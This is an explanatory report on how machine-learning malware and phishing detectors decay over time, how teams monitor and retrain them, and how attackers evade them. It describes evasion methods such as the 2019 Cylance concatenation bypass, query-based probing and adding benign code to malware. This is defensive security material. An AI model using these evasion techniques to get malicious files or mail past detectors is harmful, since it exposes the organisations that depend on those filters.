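$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}.$$

A detector's performance over time can be summarized by the average height of its performance curve. For example, monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give $(0.45+0.8+0.3)/2 = 0.775$. Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector averaged 0.64 by this measure and DREBIN averaged 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months.

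The measure works well for ranking detectors but less well for planning, because it gives the same score to a detector that stays at 0.7 and one that falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.5. Only the second urgently needs replacing, so a planner should look at the whole curve of performance over time.

### How fast detectors decay

Several newer studies use collections of samples with known dates. LAMDA, from Haque and colleagues, contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. EMBER2024 contains 3.2 million files in six formats from September 2023 to December 2024. BODMAS, which Saul and colleagues used, contains Windows programs mostly from 2019 and 2020. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested an EMBER-type classifier on files from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Alharbi and Syed cite a result by Chen et al. for an Android detector trained on one year of data.

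| Data | Time since training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMBER2024, six file formats | 1 to 12 weeks | Recall of 94.5% at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Chen et al., Android | 6 months | F1 from 0.99 to 0.76 |
| BODMAS, Windows | 1 year | F1 from 0.975 to 0.91 |
| *AsmRAG*'s test of an EMBER classifier | Up to about 18 months | F1 from 0.948 to 0.905 |
| LAMDA, Android | 2 to 3 years | Missed malware from 1.7% to 50.5% |
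| LAMDA, Android | 4 to 11 years | Missed malware at 64.1% |

Detectors seem to decay more slowly on Windows malware than on Android malware. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) also found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files. Kalný and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no significant drift within the malware families it examined, though it covered few families and only static features.

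A detector's early results can be a poor guide to its later performance. On BODMAS, in each of the first nine months, the conventional classifier missed fewer than 5% of programs from families it had trained on. It missed 11% in the tenth month and 15% in the twelfth. A team that extrapolated the trend from the first nine months would have expected very little decline.

New malware families are harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from its training data. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 0.899, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. Part of that gap arises because malicious files made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of the new-family test.

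The LAMDA figures show the effect of long neglect. The detector in the table was trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, and no sensible company would still run it unchanged in 2025. Its performance also declined unevenly, falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropping again in 2024. The 2024 drop is weak evidence, because the collection has only 817 malicious apps from 2024 and 2025.

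Meanwhile, the false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so users would have had fewer false alarms to report while the detector went from missing almost no malware to missing most of it.

All the figures from LAMDA and EMBER2024 depend on antivirus verdicts. A malicious file that no product ever recognises counts as harmless in these tests, so the true decline could be worse. The rates vary so widely that a security team shouldn't rely on a published one. It can measure its own by training a model on data up to some past date and testing it on data from each later month.

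### Six months of green lights

Suppose the invented company's learned filter loses two percentage points of recall a month, while attacks remain 1% of the mail and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%. This assumed loss is faster than the BODMAS decline and slower than the one Chen et al. reported, although those studies measured F1 rather than recall.

| Months since training | Recall | Attacks missed per day | Messages held per day | Share of held messages that are attacks |
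| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% | 40 | 2,158 | 91% |
| 2 | 94% | 120 | 2,078 | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 200 | 1,998 | 90% |
| 6 | 86% | 280 | 1,918 | 90% |

Daily misses have risen sevenfold, but every service indicator is normal: the servers are up, verdicts arrive on time and the software reports no errors. The filter still wrongly holds 198 good messages a day, so complaints don't rise. The analysts have 240 fewer messages to review each day, and nine out of ten of those they do review are still real attacks. Over the six months (180 days), about 28,800 attacks reach inboxes, compared with 7,200 if recall had stayed at 98%.

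### Retrain never, on schedule or on a signal

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares leaving a model alone, retraining it on a schedule, and retraining it only when a test signals drift. The researchers put samples from five Android malware families in date order, split them into batches of 50, and trained models to tell one family from another. Without retraining, the model from the first batch handled every later one. With scheduled retraining, each batch got a new model. With drift-based retraining, the researchers trained a new model only when one of three statistical methods found that the data had changed.

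The table gives their results for a simple neural network, averaged over 20 pairs of families.

| Policy | Average accuracy | Models trained, compared with the schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrain | 82.5% | One model in total |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | 100% |
| Retrain on a drift signal | 93.8% to 94.9% | About 31% to 42% |

Retraining on a signal brought most of the benefit with well under half the training. But the experiment's design limits how far a security team can apply this result. The models had to tell malware families apart, not separate malware from harmless software, and the samples dated from 2005 to 2020. The researchers assumed that correct labels were available immediately. They also tuned the models on the test data, so they describe the results as an upper bound. Each model learned from only 60 samples, 30 from each family, which probably makes the never-retrained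 model look worse than a neglected commercial detector would.

At the invented company, losing two points of recall means missing 40 more attacks a day, and few managers would accept that to save some computing time by retraining less often. Retraining less often makes more sense if each round needs expensive labels or lengthy checks before release.

Drift signals can also fail. A method that looks only at inputs cannot detect the gang's use of the remote-support program, because the program's features have not changed. Haque and colleagues tested CADE, a method for adapting detectors to drift, on two collections of Android apps. Its F1 score was 0.89 on the older collection but 0.44 on the newer one, LAMDA, where it missed 47% of malware. The safer policy is to set a maximum age for the model and use drift signals only to bring retraining forward.

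### Labels are slow and expensive

Retraining on new data usually requires someone to determine which recent events were malicious, though the number they have to label can be small. Saul and colleagues retrained a conventional classifier every month on an extra 1% of the previous month's files, or about 66 files.

Average recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%. But more than half of that collection was malware. A random sample of 66 of the invented company's messages would contain less than one attack on average, so its analysts would need to concentrate on user reports and messages that scored near the threshold.

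Reliable labels also take time. To build EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days after a file first appeared before collecting its final verdicts. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research finding that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year.

This delay can matter more than the retraining schedule. Suppose the company's filter loses two points of recall for every month that its newest labelled data age. If labels take $L$ months to arrive and the company retrains every $T$ months, the average number of attacks missed per day is

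$$40 + 40\left(L + \frac{T}{2}\right).$$

With immediate labels, monthly retraining gives 60 misses a day, quarterly retraining 100 and half-yearly retraining 160. With a three-month label delay, even monthly retraining gives 180 misses a day. Cutting a month from the delay therefore prevents twice as many misses as cutting a month from the interval between retrainings.

If a team substitutes the detector's own verdicts because they are free and immediate, every attack the filter misses enters the next training set as an example of good mail. In the six-month example, that would be 28,800 attacks. The new model learns to pass similar messages, which produces more wrong labels for the model after it. Testing the filter against its own verdicts would not expose the problem, because its measured recall would always be 100%.

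Using many detectors reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. A team that trained on the first day's verdicts would have labelled all of them harmless.

Some researchers train a model on its own verdicts, called pseudo-labels. Berruz Chungata and colleagues mention one such method, MORPH, for adapting malware detectors to drift. This approach is most dangerous when the detector is confidently wrong, so a team that uses it needs a separate test set with labels from people or later investigations.

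### Whether language models age better

Trident, built by Saul and colleagues, is the most promising attempt to avoid frequent retraining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read sandbox logs from 4,307 malicious programs and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour. The researchers kept the 8,648 that passed their checks, which included flagging none of 7,006 harmless programs. Trident decides by majority vote among these rules, Gemini's own assessment of the log and a conventional classifier that uses static features.

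The detector's F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the test year, with no retraining. Its average recall was 96.4%, compared with 95.8% for the conventional classifier with monthly updates, and its false-positive rate was 0.03%, compared with 0.08%.

The behavioural features probably explain part of this, since malware authors need new techniques to change what a program does. In 11 of the 12 months, the rules, with Gemini deciding the uncertain cases, missed a smaller share of programs from new families than the conventional classifier did. But behaviour alone was not enough, since Neurlux, an older neural network that also reads behaviour logs, started slightly ahead of the rules and fell behind them in the second half of the year. The language model's general knowledge also seems to help. For example, it can recognise Spotify as a music service, where a smaller model might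 treat the name as a sign of malware.

That general knowledge also makes the result harder to interpret. Gemini's training data run to January 2025, while the test programs date from 2019 and 2020, so it may have learned about techniques that emerged during the test year, which the conventional classifier could not have done. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with malware from 2026, and the new rules caught 93.9% of 589 test files, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. But the programs used to write the rules were also from 2026, so this did not test how the rules would perform a year later. A better test would freeze a set of rules today and score them on malware that appears over the next year.

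*AsmRAG* offers some further support. Its system uses a language model and looks up known programs with functionally similar code. The system's F1 score fell by 1.7 points between the earliest and latest test files, while the EMBER classifier's fell by 4.3 points.

Trident is also slow. A sandbox run can take five minutes or more, while Microsoft Defender holds an unknown file for only ten seconds by default. Some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing suspicious there, so the rules have little to match. For now, this kind of system looks more useful as a second check on doubtful files than as a replacement for a fast detector.

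### Why an older model is no cure

Restoring the last known good version is often the right response to a bad model release, but it usually makes the effects of drift worse. Suppose the company's current filter is six months old and has 86% recall. If the previous version is three months older and has aged at the same rate, its recall is now 80%, and restoring it would raise the number of missed attacks from 280 to 400 a day. This is consistent with the LAMDA data, in which Haque and colleagues found that the features of apps generally differed more the further apart their years were.

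Old attacks that return are an exception. Training only on recent data can make a model lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An older version might then recognise a revived malware family that the current one misses.

The company can compare the two versions by running both on recent mail with reliable labels, including attacks that users or investigators found after the current filter missed them. Restoring the older version makes sense if it does better, but if it does worse, the company needs to retrain on newer data. While it gathers the labels, it can lower the filter's threshold, which will catch more attacks but also produce more false positives. After six months of drift, its analysts have time to review 1,082 more alerts a day, so they can handle the extra false positives.

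## Noticing that a detector is failing when the right answers are unknown

A company can retrain a drifting filter only after someone notices the drift. Analysts at the invented company check every message the filter holds, so they learn about its false positives the same day. Nobody checks the 197,842 messages it passes, so the 40 attacks among them go unnoticed.

The most common way to detect drift is to track a model's error rate. Kalný and colleagues point out that this has limited use for malware, because correct labels usually arrive too late. The usual substitute is to watch for changes in the inputs or in the mix of predictions and treat them as proxies for performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and industry articles.

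Suppose the filter's recall falls from 98% to 80%, while attacks remain 1% of the mail and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%. The table shows the average results of several checks before and after the fall.

| Check | At 98% recall | At 80% recall | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages held per day | 2,158 | 1,798 | Also falls when attackers send less |
| Messages per day that the old rules flag and the filter passes | 1,021 | 1,309 | Excludes attacks that fool both |
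| Attacks found in 1,500 random passed messages | 0.3 | 3 | Takes a lot of analysts' time |
| Misses among 200 planted test attacks | 4 | 40 | Covers only known kinds of attack |
| Attacks that users report per day, if they report 5% of misses | 2 | 20 | Users must recognise the attack |

### Testing the inputs

Input tests compare recent data with a reference sample, and they need no labels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one feature and finds the largest gap between its two cumulative distributions. The population stability index (PSI) sorts the feature's values into bins and adds up the differences:

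$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of the reference and recent data in bin $i$. Many teams raise an alarm when it exceeds 0.2.

These tests can raise many false alarms on small samples. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income records. Each day's batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm at every batch size. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. Some correction is still necessary in principle, because a team that tests 100 unchanged features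 a day at the usual 5% level should expect five false alarms each day.

By contrast, the KS test can be too sensitive for a busy mail filter. With 200,000 messages in each sample, it raises an alarm when two distributions differ by about 0.4 percentage points, so the usual change in mail on a Saturday could set it off. PSI is better here because its threshold is based on the size of a change rather than on whether chance could explain it.

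Neither test is well suited to finding new attacks. Only 1% of the company's mail is malicious, so even if every attacker adopted new methods at once, the distribution of any feature across all mail would shift by at most one percentage point. Changes in ordinary mail could easily hide a shift that small.

Some harmful changes don't show up when each feature is tested separately. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), changing how one variable depended on another substantially reduced the classifier's precision, but single-feature tests gave no reliable alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that fraudsters can change their methods while deliberately keeping the overall distribution of inputs the same.

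### Scores and alert counts

The share of messages a filter holds is $a = br + (1-b)f$, with base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ as before. Analysts who know $a$ and $f$ still have one equation with two unknowns, $b$ and $r$. The fall from 2,158 held messages to 1,798 could mean that recall has dropped to 80%, or that attackers are sending 18% fewer messages.

*DriftGuard* (2026) describes a technique that uses a classifier's own predictions to estimate how the base rate has changed. In the company's case, this amounts to solving the equation for $b$ with the old recall. If recall has fallen to 80%, the result is a base rate of 0.82%, and the company would wrongly conclude that it was being attacked less often.

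The full distribution of scores is more informative than the number of flagged messages. If messages that would once have scored 0.95 now score 0.6, engineers may notice the drop before the scores fall below the threshold. They will not notice attacks that score like ordinary mail from the start.

A language-model analyst may not produce a score that its operators can plot. They can instead track the share of alerts it closes and how often its searches return no records. The second measure is useful because the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed far more alerts about real attacks after empty searches.

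### Disagreement with a second detector

The company still has its old rules and can run them in the background. If the two filters make mistakes independently, the rules will flag 1,021 messages a day that the learned filter passes, of which 32 are attacks. After the learned filter's recall falls to 80%, they will flag 1,309, of which 320 are attacks. Analysts who review 100 of these messages will then find about 24 attacks instead of 3, a much clearer change than in the daily count.

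The independence assumption is optimistic, because an attack that resembles ordinary mail may get past both filters. Even under that assumption, the number of attacks that get past both rises from 8 to 80 a day, and this check finds none of them.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that checks a model against alternative versions of itself. D3M learns a range of plausible versions of the model's last layer. On normal data, it measures the highest rate at which any of these versions disagrees with the main model, and repeats this many times to establish a normal range. It then raises an alarm when the rate on a new batch exceeds, for example, 90% of the normal values.

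On tissue images from different hospitals, D3M detected a real loss of performance 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% from 50. On heart-disease records, it detected a loss only 69% of the time from 50 patients, and the results varied widely between runs. These tests did not involve attackers. D3M relies on disagreement between versions of a model, so it has no signal to measure if every version confidently lets a new attack through.

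### Conformal rejection

The checks above judge a batch of events. Conformal rejection judges each prediction separately and sets aside those that past examples don't support. Jordaney and colleagues applied it to malware in 2017 with a system called Transcend. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed a faster successor called Transcendent. Both systems work as follows:

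1. A nonconformity measure gives each example a score that is higher the less it resembles other examples of its class. For a detector that draws a straight boundary between malicious and harmless, the score can be higher the closer an example lies to the boundary.
2. The system takes the class that the detector predicted for a new event and compares the event with calibration examples of that class, whose labels are known. The event's p-value is the share of those examples that are at least as strange: $p = |\{\alpha \in S : \alpha \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}\}| / |S|$, where $S$ holds their scores.
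3. The system compares the p-value with a threshold for that class, which engineers set in advance to separate correct from incorrect predictions in the calibration data.
4. If the p-value is below the threshold, the system rejects the prediction and quarantines the event for an analyst or another tool.

Suppose the filter labels a message good, but only 12 of 1,000 good calibration messages are at least as strange as that one. The p-value is 0.012, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the message goes to an analyst.

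The detector's own confidence is a weaker guide than the p-values. Its confidence scores usually add up to 100% across the known classes, so a message unlike anything in the training data can still get 95% for one of them. The p-values are calculated separately for each class, so they can all be low.

Transcend had to retrain the detector once for every training example. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent can instead hold back one part of the training data for calibration, which took 11.5 hours, or rotate through ten parts and take a majority vote, which took about 36 hours.

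The detector was trained and calibrated on Android apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, it became worse than random guessing in under a year. With the single held-back part, the F1 score of the accepted predictions averaged 0.76 over the four years, against 0.44 for all predictions without rejection. With rotation, the corresponding scores were 0.95 and 0.48. Scores for accepted predictions leave out the hardest cases, but rejecting cases using the detector's own probabilities gave only 0.39 and 0.53, so the p-values clearly helped.

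The rejection rate is also a warning sign that needs no labels, since it rose each year as the detector aged. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, and Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. They calibrated Transcendent to reject up to 15% of apps. At that rate, the invented company would have up to 30,000 rejected messages a day. Its analysts have time for only 842 more reviews a day, enough for a rejection rate of about 0.4%.

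### CADE

*CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argued that measures of strangeness like Transcend's work poorly when examples have thousands of features, because distances between them become uninformative. CADE instead learns its own measure of distance by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each example into a few numbers and rebuilds an approximation of the original from them. An added training penalty pulls examples of the same class together in the compressed space and pushes different classes apart.

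It then finds the centre of each class and the typical distance of that class's members from it. For a new example at distance $d_i$ from the centre of class $i$, the drift score is

$$A = \min_i \frac{|d_i - \tilde d_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i},$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of the class's own members and $\mathrm{MAD}_i$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances vary. An example with a score above 3.5 counts as drifting, and analysts start with the ones furthest from any centre.

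To explain a drifting example, CADE searches for a small set of feature values that, when replaced with those of a typical member of the nearest class, bring the example as close as possible to the centre of that class. The replaced features show the analyst what is new, such as an unfamiliar permission in an app. Standard explanation methods look for changes that would move an example across a decision boundary, but a drifting example is often too far from the boundary for any small change to do this.

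Yang and colleagues tested CADE by leaving one malware family out of the training data and checking whether it could find that family. On 3,317 malicious Android apps, CADE's F1 score for finding the unseen family was 0.96 and Transcend's was 0.80. On network traffic, the scores were 0.96 and 0.65. Each score is taken at the best stopping point in a ranked list, so an analyst who didn't know where to stop would do worse. The experiment mainly tests detection of new families and is weaker evidence about gradual change within old ones.

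### Later tests of both methods

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), the last of whom also worked on Transcendent, put both methods through a harder test. They used about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, gave each detector 400 new labels a month to learn from, and checked whether its uncertainty scores indicated its mistakes.

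Even the best of 16 methods for scoring uncertainty missed most of the detector's errors. The 400 apps it rated most uncertain in a month included 31% of that month's errors, compared with 12% expected from random selection. CADE's distance score was close to chance by the end. Given one wrong and one right prediction, it ranked the wrong one as more uncertain 56% of the time in the first six months and 51% in the last six. Of the 1% of predictions it rated least uncertain, 17% were wrong, about twice the overall error rate.

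CADE probably missed these apps because it looks for examples far from every known class, and many of them were close to one. Malware that resembles harmless software is near the centre of the harmless class. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) suggests that CADE's autoencoder, being separate from the classifier, can also overlook the patterns the classifier relies on.

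Transcendent did better, raising the F1 score of accepted predictions by 6 to 7 percentage points, though only to 45% at best, and the detectors inside it declined about as fast as they did without it. This experiment differed from the earlier one because Herzog and colleagues used newer apps, retrained every month and set the thresholds without labels. Still, nine of the 16 scoring methods made the accepted predictions worse, so a security team should test a rejection method on its own timestamped data before relying on it.

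### Random audits and planted attacks

Analysts can also look for misses directly by inspecting a random sample of passed mail. When recall falls from 98% to 80%, the share of passed messages that are attacks rises from about 0.02% to 0.2%. If that share is $m$, a sample of $n$ messages contains at least one attack with probability $1-(1-m)^n$. For $m$ = 0.2%, that probability reaches 95% at about 1,500 messages, which would take nearly two days of the analysts' spare capacity.

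A single miss is weak evidence because a healthy filter would miss at least one message in a sample of that size about a quarter of the time. A better rule is to inspect about 3,100 messages and raise an alarm at three misses. This detects the fall 95% of the time and gives a false alarm about 3% of the time, but it takes twice the work.

Sampling more heavily from messages the filter is unsure about would reduce the number that need checking. If misses were as concentrated among those messages as errors were under the best score in Herzog and colleagues' test, the audit would need about 570 messages instead of 1,500. However, an audit limited to uncertain messages would never find an attack that the filter confidently passed, so part of the sample should stay random.

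Planted attacks give much more information per test. The company sends itself 200 harmless imitations of known attacks by the same route as real mail, and removes any that get through before users see them. A healthy filter misses about 4 of them, and a filter with 80% recall misses about 40. If the company investigates whenever 10 or more get through, a healthy filter causes a false alarm less than 1% of the time, and even a fall to 94% recall sets off the alarm about three times in four. Engineers need to keep the planted messages out of the training data and replace them regularly, or the filter may learn to recognise these particular messages.

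Planted attacks test only for the kinds of attack that someone has thought of. Suppose a new kind of phishing makes up a fifth of attacks and the filter lets all of it through. True recall is then 78%, but the filter still misses only about 4 of the planted attacks. A random audit can expose the new kind if the analysts recognise it.

User reports can also expose new attacks, and they take little effort from the security team. But users report the attacks they recognise, which are probably the least dangerous. A training course on phishing can also double the number of reports even if the filter is working as well as before.

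### Alarms about harmless change

Critics of drift detection argue that its alarms mostly track harmless changes, and there is good evidence for this. Nguyen and colleagues studied a model that predicted hospital deaths from records made before 2018. The model lost little or no accuracy over the following years, yet the standard drift tests they compared with D3M raised more alarms than D3M did.

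Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive periods of malware data and checked whether changes in the trees' rules were followed by a loss of accuracy. Only one of the combinations they tried gave a positive correlation for every pair of malware families, and because they tried many, that result may be partly due to chance.

Even a correct alarm can do harm if the response is wrong. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that learn continuously from a stream of data. More correct alarms were associated with higher model error in 12 of 29 configurations and with lower error in only two. This is a correlation, but one plausible explanation is that models that adapt at every alarm discard useful experience.

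The objection is strongest against tests on all inputs. Kalný and colleagues cite research on Android apps in which changes in harmless apps had little effect on a detector's performance. If mail is similar, a test on the company's whole mail stream mostly measures changes in the harmless 99%, which matter least. The objection is weaker against Transcendent, because in Barbero and colleagues' test the rejection rate for malware moved with the detector's performance while the rate for harmless apps stayed fairly stable. The company can still use drift alarms if it responds to them with a small step, such as auditing 100 messages, and waits for measured misses before doing anything larger.

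### Objectives, error budgets and triggers

A service-level objective is a target for the quality of a service over a set period. Engineers commonly set one for availability, and a security team can set one for detection. The invented company might aim to catch at least 95% of planted attacks over four weeks. If it plants 200 a week, it can miss up to 40 of the 800 and still meet the target. Those 40 allowed misses are its error budget.

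A healthy filter uses 16 of the 40 misses in the budget. At 94% recall, the filter misses 12 a week and exhausts the budget in the fourth week. At 80% recall, it exhausts the budget in about a week. The company therefore responds quickly to a sudden failure and more slowly to gradual drift. It also needs a limit on false positives, because engineers could otherwise meet the objective by blocking far too much mail. It can measure false positives daily from the held mail.

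The company can then attach a response to each measured condition:

| Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Drift alarm, or a jump in rejections or user reports | Audit 100 messages that the rules flag and the filter passes |
| 10 or more misses among a week's 200 planted attacks | Investigate and begin a random audit |
| Four-week budget of 40 misses exhausted | Lower the threshold and retrain |
| Filter misses clearly more attacks than the old rules, in planted tests and audits | Switch to the old rules |

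The last trigger depends on comparing the filter with the rules because switching is worthwhile only if the rules are better. Even at 80% recall, the filter misses no more attacks than the rules do and holds far fewer good messages.

Because serious detector failures are rare, false alarms about them can outnumber real ones. Suppose the filter seriously degrades twice a year and a daily test always catches it. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the team gets about four false alarms a year and two real ones. At 5%, it gets about 18 false alarms, and staff may start to ignore the test or switch it off, as Singh warns. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a sensible trigger, which raises an alarm when a model's error is too far above its normal level, rather than whenever the data change, and controls the false-alarm rate.

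A more sensitive trigger makes sense when the fallback does little harm. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy of vehicles that read road signs with a neural network. A vehicle automatically switches to a simpler form of cruise control when a statistical test finds that an image differs from the training data (p < 0.01). A false alarm there might slow the vehicle, but a mail filter that switched automatically on the same evidence could let hundreds of attacks through.

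Alharbi and Syed propose a fair way to compare triggers for malware detectors. They adjust each trigger to the same false-alarm rate and count the weeks between a significant drop in performance and the alarm. A security team could do the same with its own past data once the late labels arrive, and use the results to choose its thresholds.

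## Detectors gamed by attackers

When an audit finds attacks among the messages a filter passed, the company has to work out whether the cause is evasion, drift or tampering. Drift, unlike evasion, can happen without anyone trying to fool the detector. A gang may change its lures because victims have stopped falling for the old ones, and the filter's recall drops as a side effect. With tampering, the message may be quite ordinary.

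*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that malware authors keep adapting partly to avoid detection, so some of the drift that researchers measure is the combined effect of many people's evasion.

When a filter misses an attack message, engineers can rescore the message with a trusted copy of the same filter version. A different score suggests something has changed in the live system. If the scores match, engineers can remove whatever looks out of place and score the rest. A sharp rise in the score means the removed part was hiding the attack, which points to evasion. If the score barely moves, drift is more likely, though a careful attacker may have spread the changes through the whole message.

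### Why probing works

A detector measures features that correlated with harm in its training data. Attackers can often change those features while keeping the attack harmful, for instance by adding harmless code to a malicious program.

An attacker can get past a filter without knowing how it works by trying enough variants of an attack. Suppose each new variant has an independent 2% chance of passing a filter with 98% recall. The chance that at least one of $n$ variants passes is $1-0.98^n$, which reaches half at 35 variants and 95% at 149. The attacker can then send the successful variant to every employee, and the filter will catch none of the copies, regardless of its average recall.

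Feedback speeds up an attacker's search for a way past a detector. An attacker who sees a numerical score can tell whether each small change helped, but one who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" learns less. McFadden and colleagues showed that this verdict is enough to evade detection. They trained a program on substitute detectors, then tested it against seven kinds of Android malware detector trained on different data. The program could add pieces of code from harmless apps to the malware, and its only feedback from the target was whether the result was still flagged.

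| Method, using the same code pieces | Feedback from the target | Malware that evaded detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained program | Up to 20 verdicts per sample | 78.8% |
| Random changes | Up to 20 verdicts per sample | 59.4% |
| Trained program, changes prepared on the substitute | None | 43.3% |

The detectors had caught all of this malware before the changes. Random changes with feedback worked better than skilled preparation without it, which is a good reason to restrict what attackers can learn. But 43.3% is still a high success rate, and the trained program needed only 7.4 verdicts per sample on average, so a limit of 20 attempts per account would hardly slow it down.

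### Why attackers use cheap methods

Much academic research on evasion uses gradients, which show how a detector's score would respond to a small change in each feature. Computing them directly requires access to the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for traces of such methods in a commercial phishing detector's records from July 2022. The detector had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain, and the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion.

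The attackers used simple tricks. They altered the style of a company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped the image on 20 and left the name out on 16. The researchers could not rule out that some attacker had used gradients, but nothing they saw required it. Their sample also excludes pages that the detector confidently passed, and any more sophisticated attacks would probably be among those.

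In a 2021 contest, teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but it had two people and finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because it waited to see how its rivals did. One person working alone came third and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had automated them and probably spent little human effort. A limit on queries therefore makes evasion harder mainly by forcing attackers to replace automation with expertise.

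*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that simple blind changes are the practical threat to network detectors, citing the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace gradients with random trial and error. Skilled evasion could also become a practical threat if programs like REPLICANT make it as easy as guessing.

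### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Cylance sold an antivirus product that classified programs with a neural network. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, published a way to bypass it. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week. The researchers chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, so they could study it on their own machines, where nobody could limit their attempts.

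Researchers found that Cylance's antivirus model was strongly biased in favour of one video game. Appending text from the game to a malicious file changed the file's score enough for it to pass, without changing what the program did. This worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, and judges the effort needed to be low at either rate.

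SC Media reported that the bias came from programmers exempting some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false positives. If so, a fix for false positives made it easier for attackers to get malware through. An exemption is safer when it depends on something attackers cannot forge, such as a publisher's cryptographic signature.

Cylance released a fix three days after publication. It added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the known attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features by tampering with files. It advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

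### How far hardening helps

Engineers can also try to close such gaps before anyone exploits them. In adversarial training, they generate evasive variants of known malware, label them malicious and retrain the detector on them. The training solves

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f_\phi(x'),\, y\big)\right].$$

The inner step searches for the change to a sample $x$ that produces the largest error $L$, and the outer step adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of the detector $f$ to reduce that error. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the defender has thought of, and the training provides no guarantee for changes outside it.

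McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors for 15 rounds against a simulated attacker who could see the detectors' scores. When both sides had the full collection of code pieces, the attacker succeeded against 9.9% of samples. When the researchers hardened the detectors with only half of the pieces, an attacker limited to that same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. Real attackers rarely see scores, so these results are close to a worst case. Still, a low evasion rate in a vendor's test is little evidence of robustness unless the vendor also states which changes the test allowed.

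Hardening also made the detectors perform worse on unmodified apps at first. In the first month of testing, their average F1 score on these apps was 0.748, compared with 0.804 for detectors without hardening.

Ordinary retraining on recent malware does not provide the same protection. The researchers compared several policies over three years against an attack that never changed:

| Policy | Average F1 score over time | Success of the fixed attack |
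| --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrain | 0.267 | 99.9% |
| Retrain monthly on 400 new labels | 0.498 | 98.2% |
| Harden once | 0.295 | 0.1% |
| Harden once, then retrain monthly | 0.479 | 19.4% |
| Retrain monthly, adding evasive variants of new malware | 0.490 | 0.6% |

Monthly retraining repaired much of the damage from drift but barely reduced the attack's success. Adding evasive variants to the training data each month addressed both problems. The resulting near-zero attack success rates overstate the defense's strength, because the tested attacker never adapted, and one who found new kinds of changes would succeed more often.

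### Analysts that read the attacker's words

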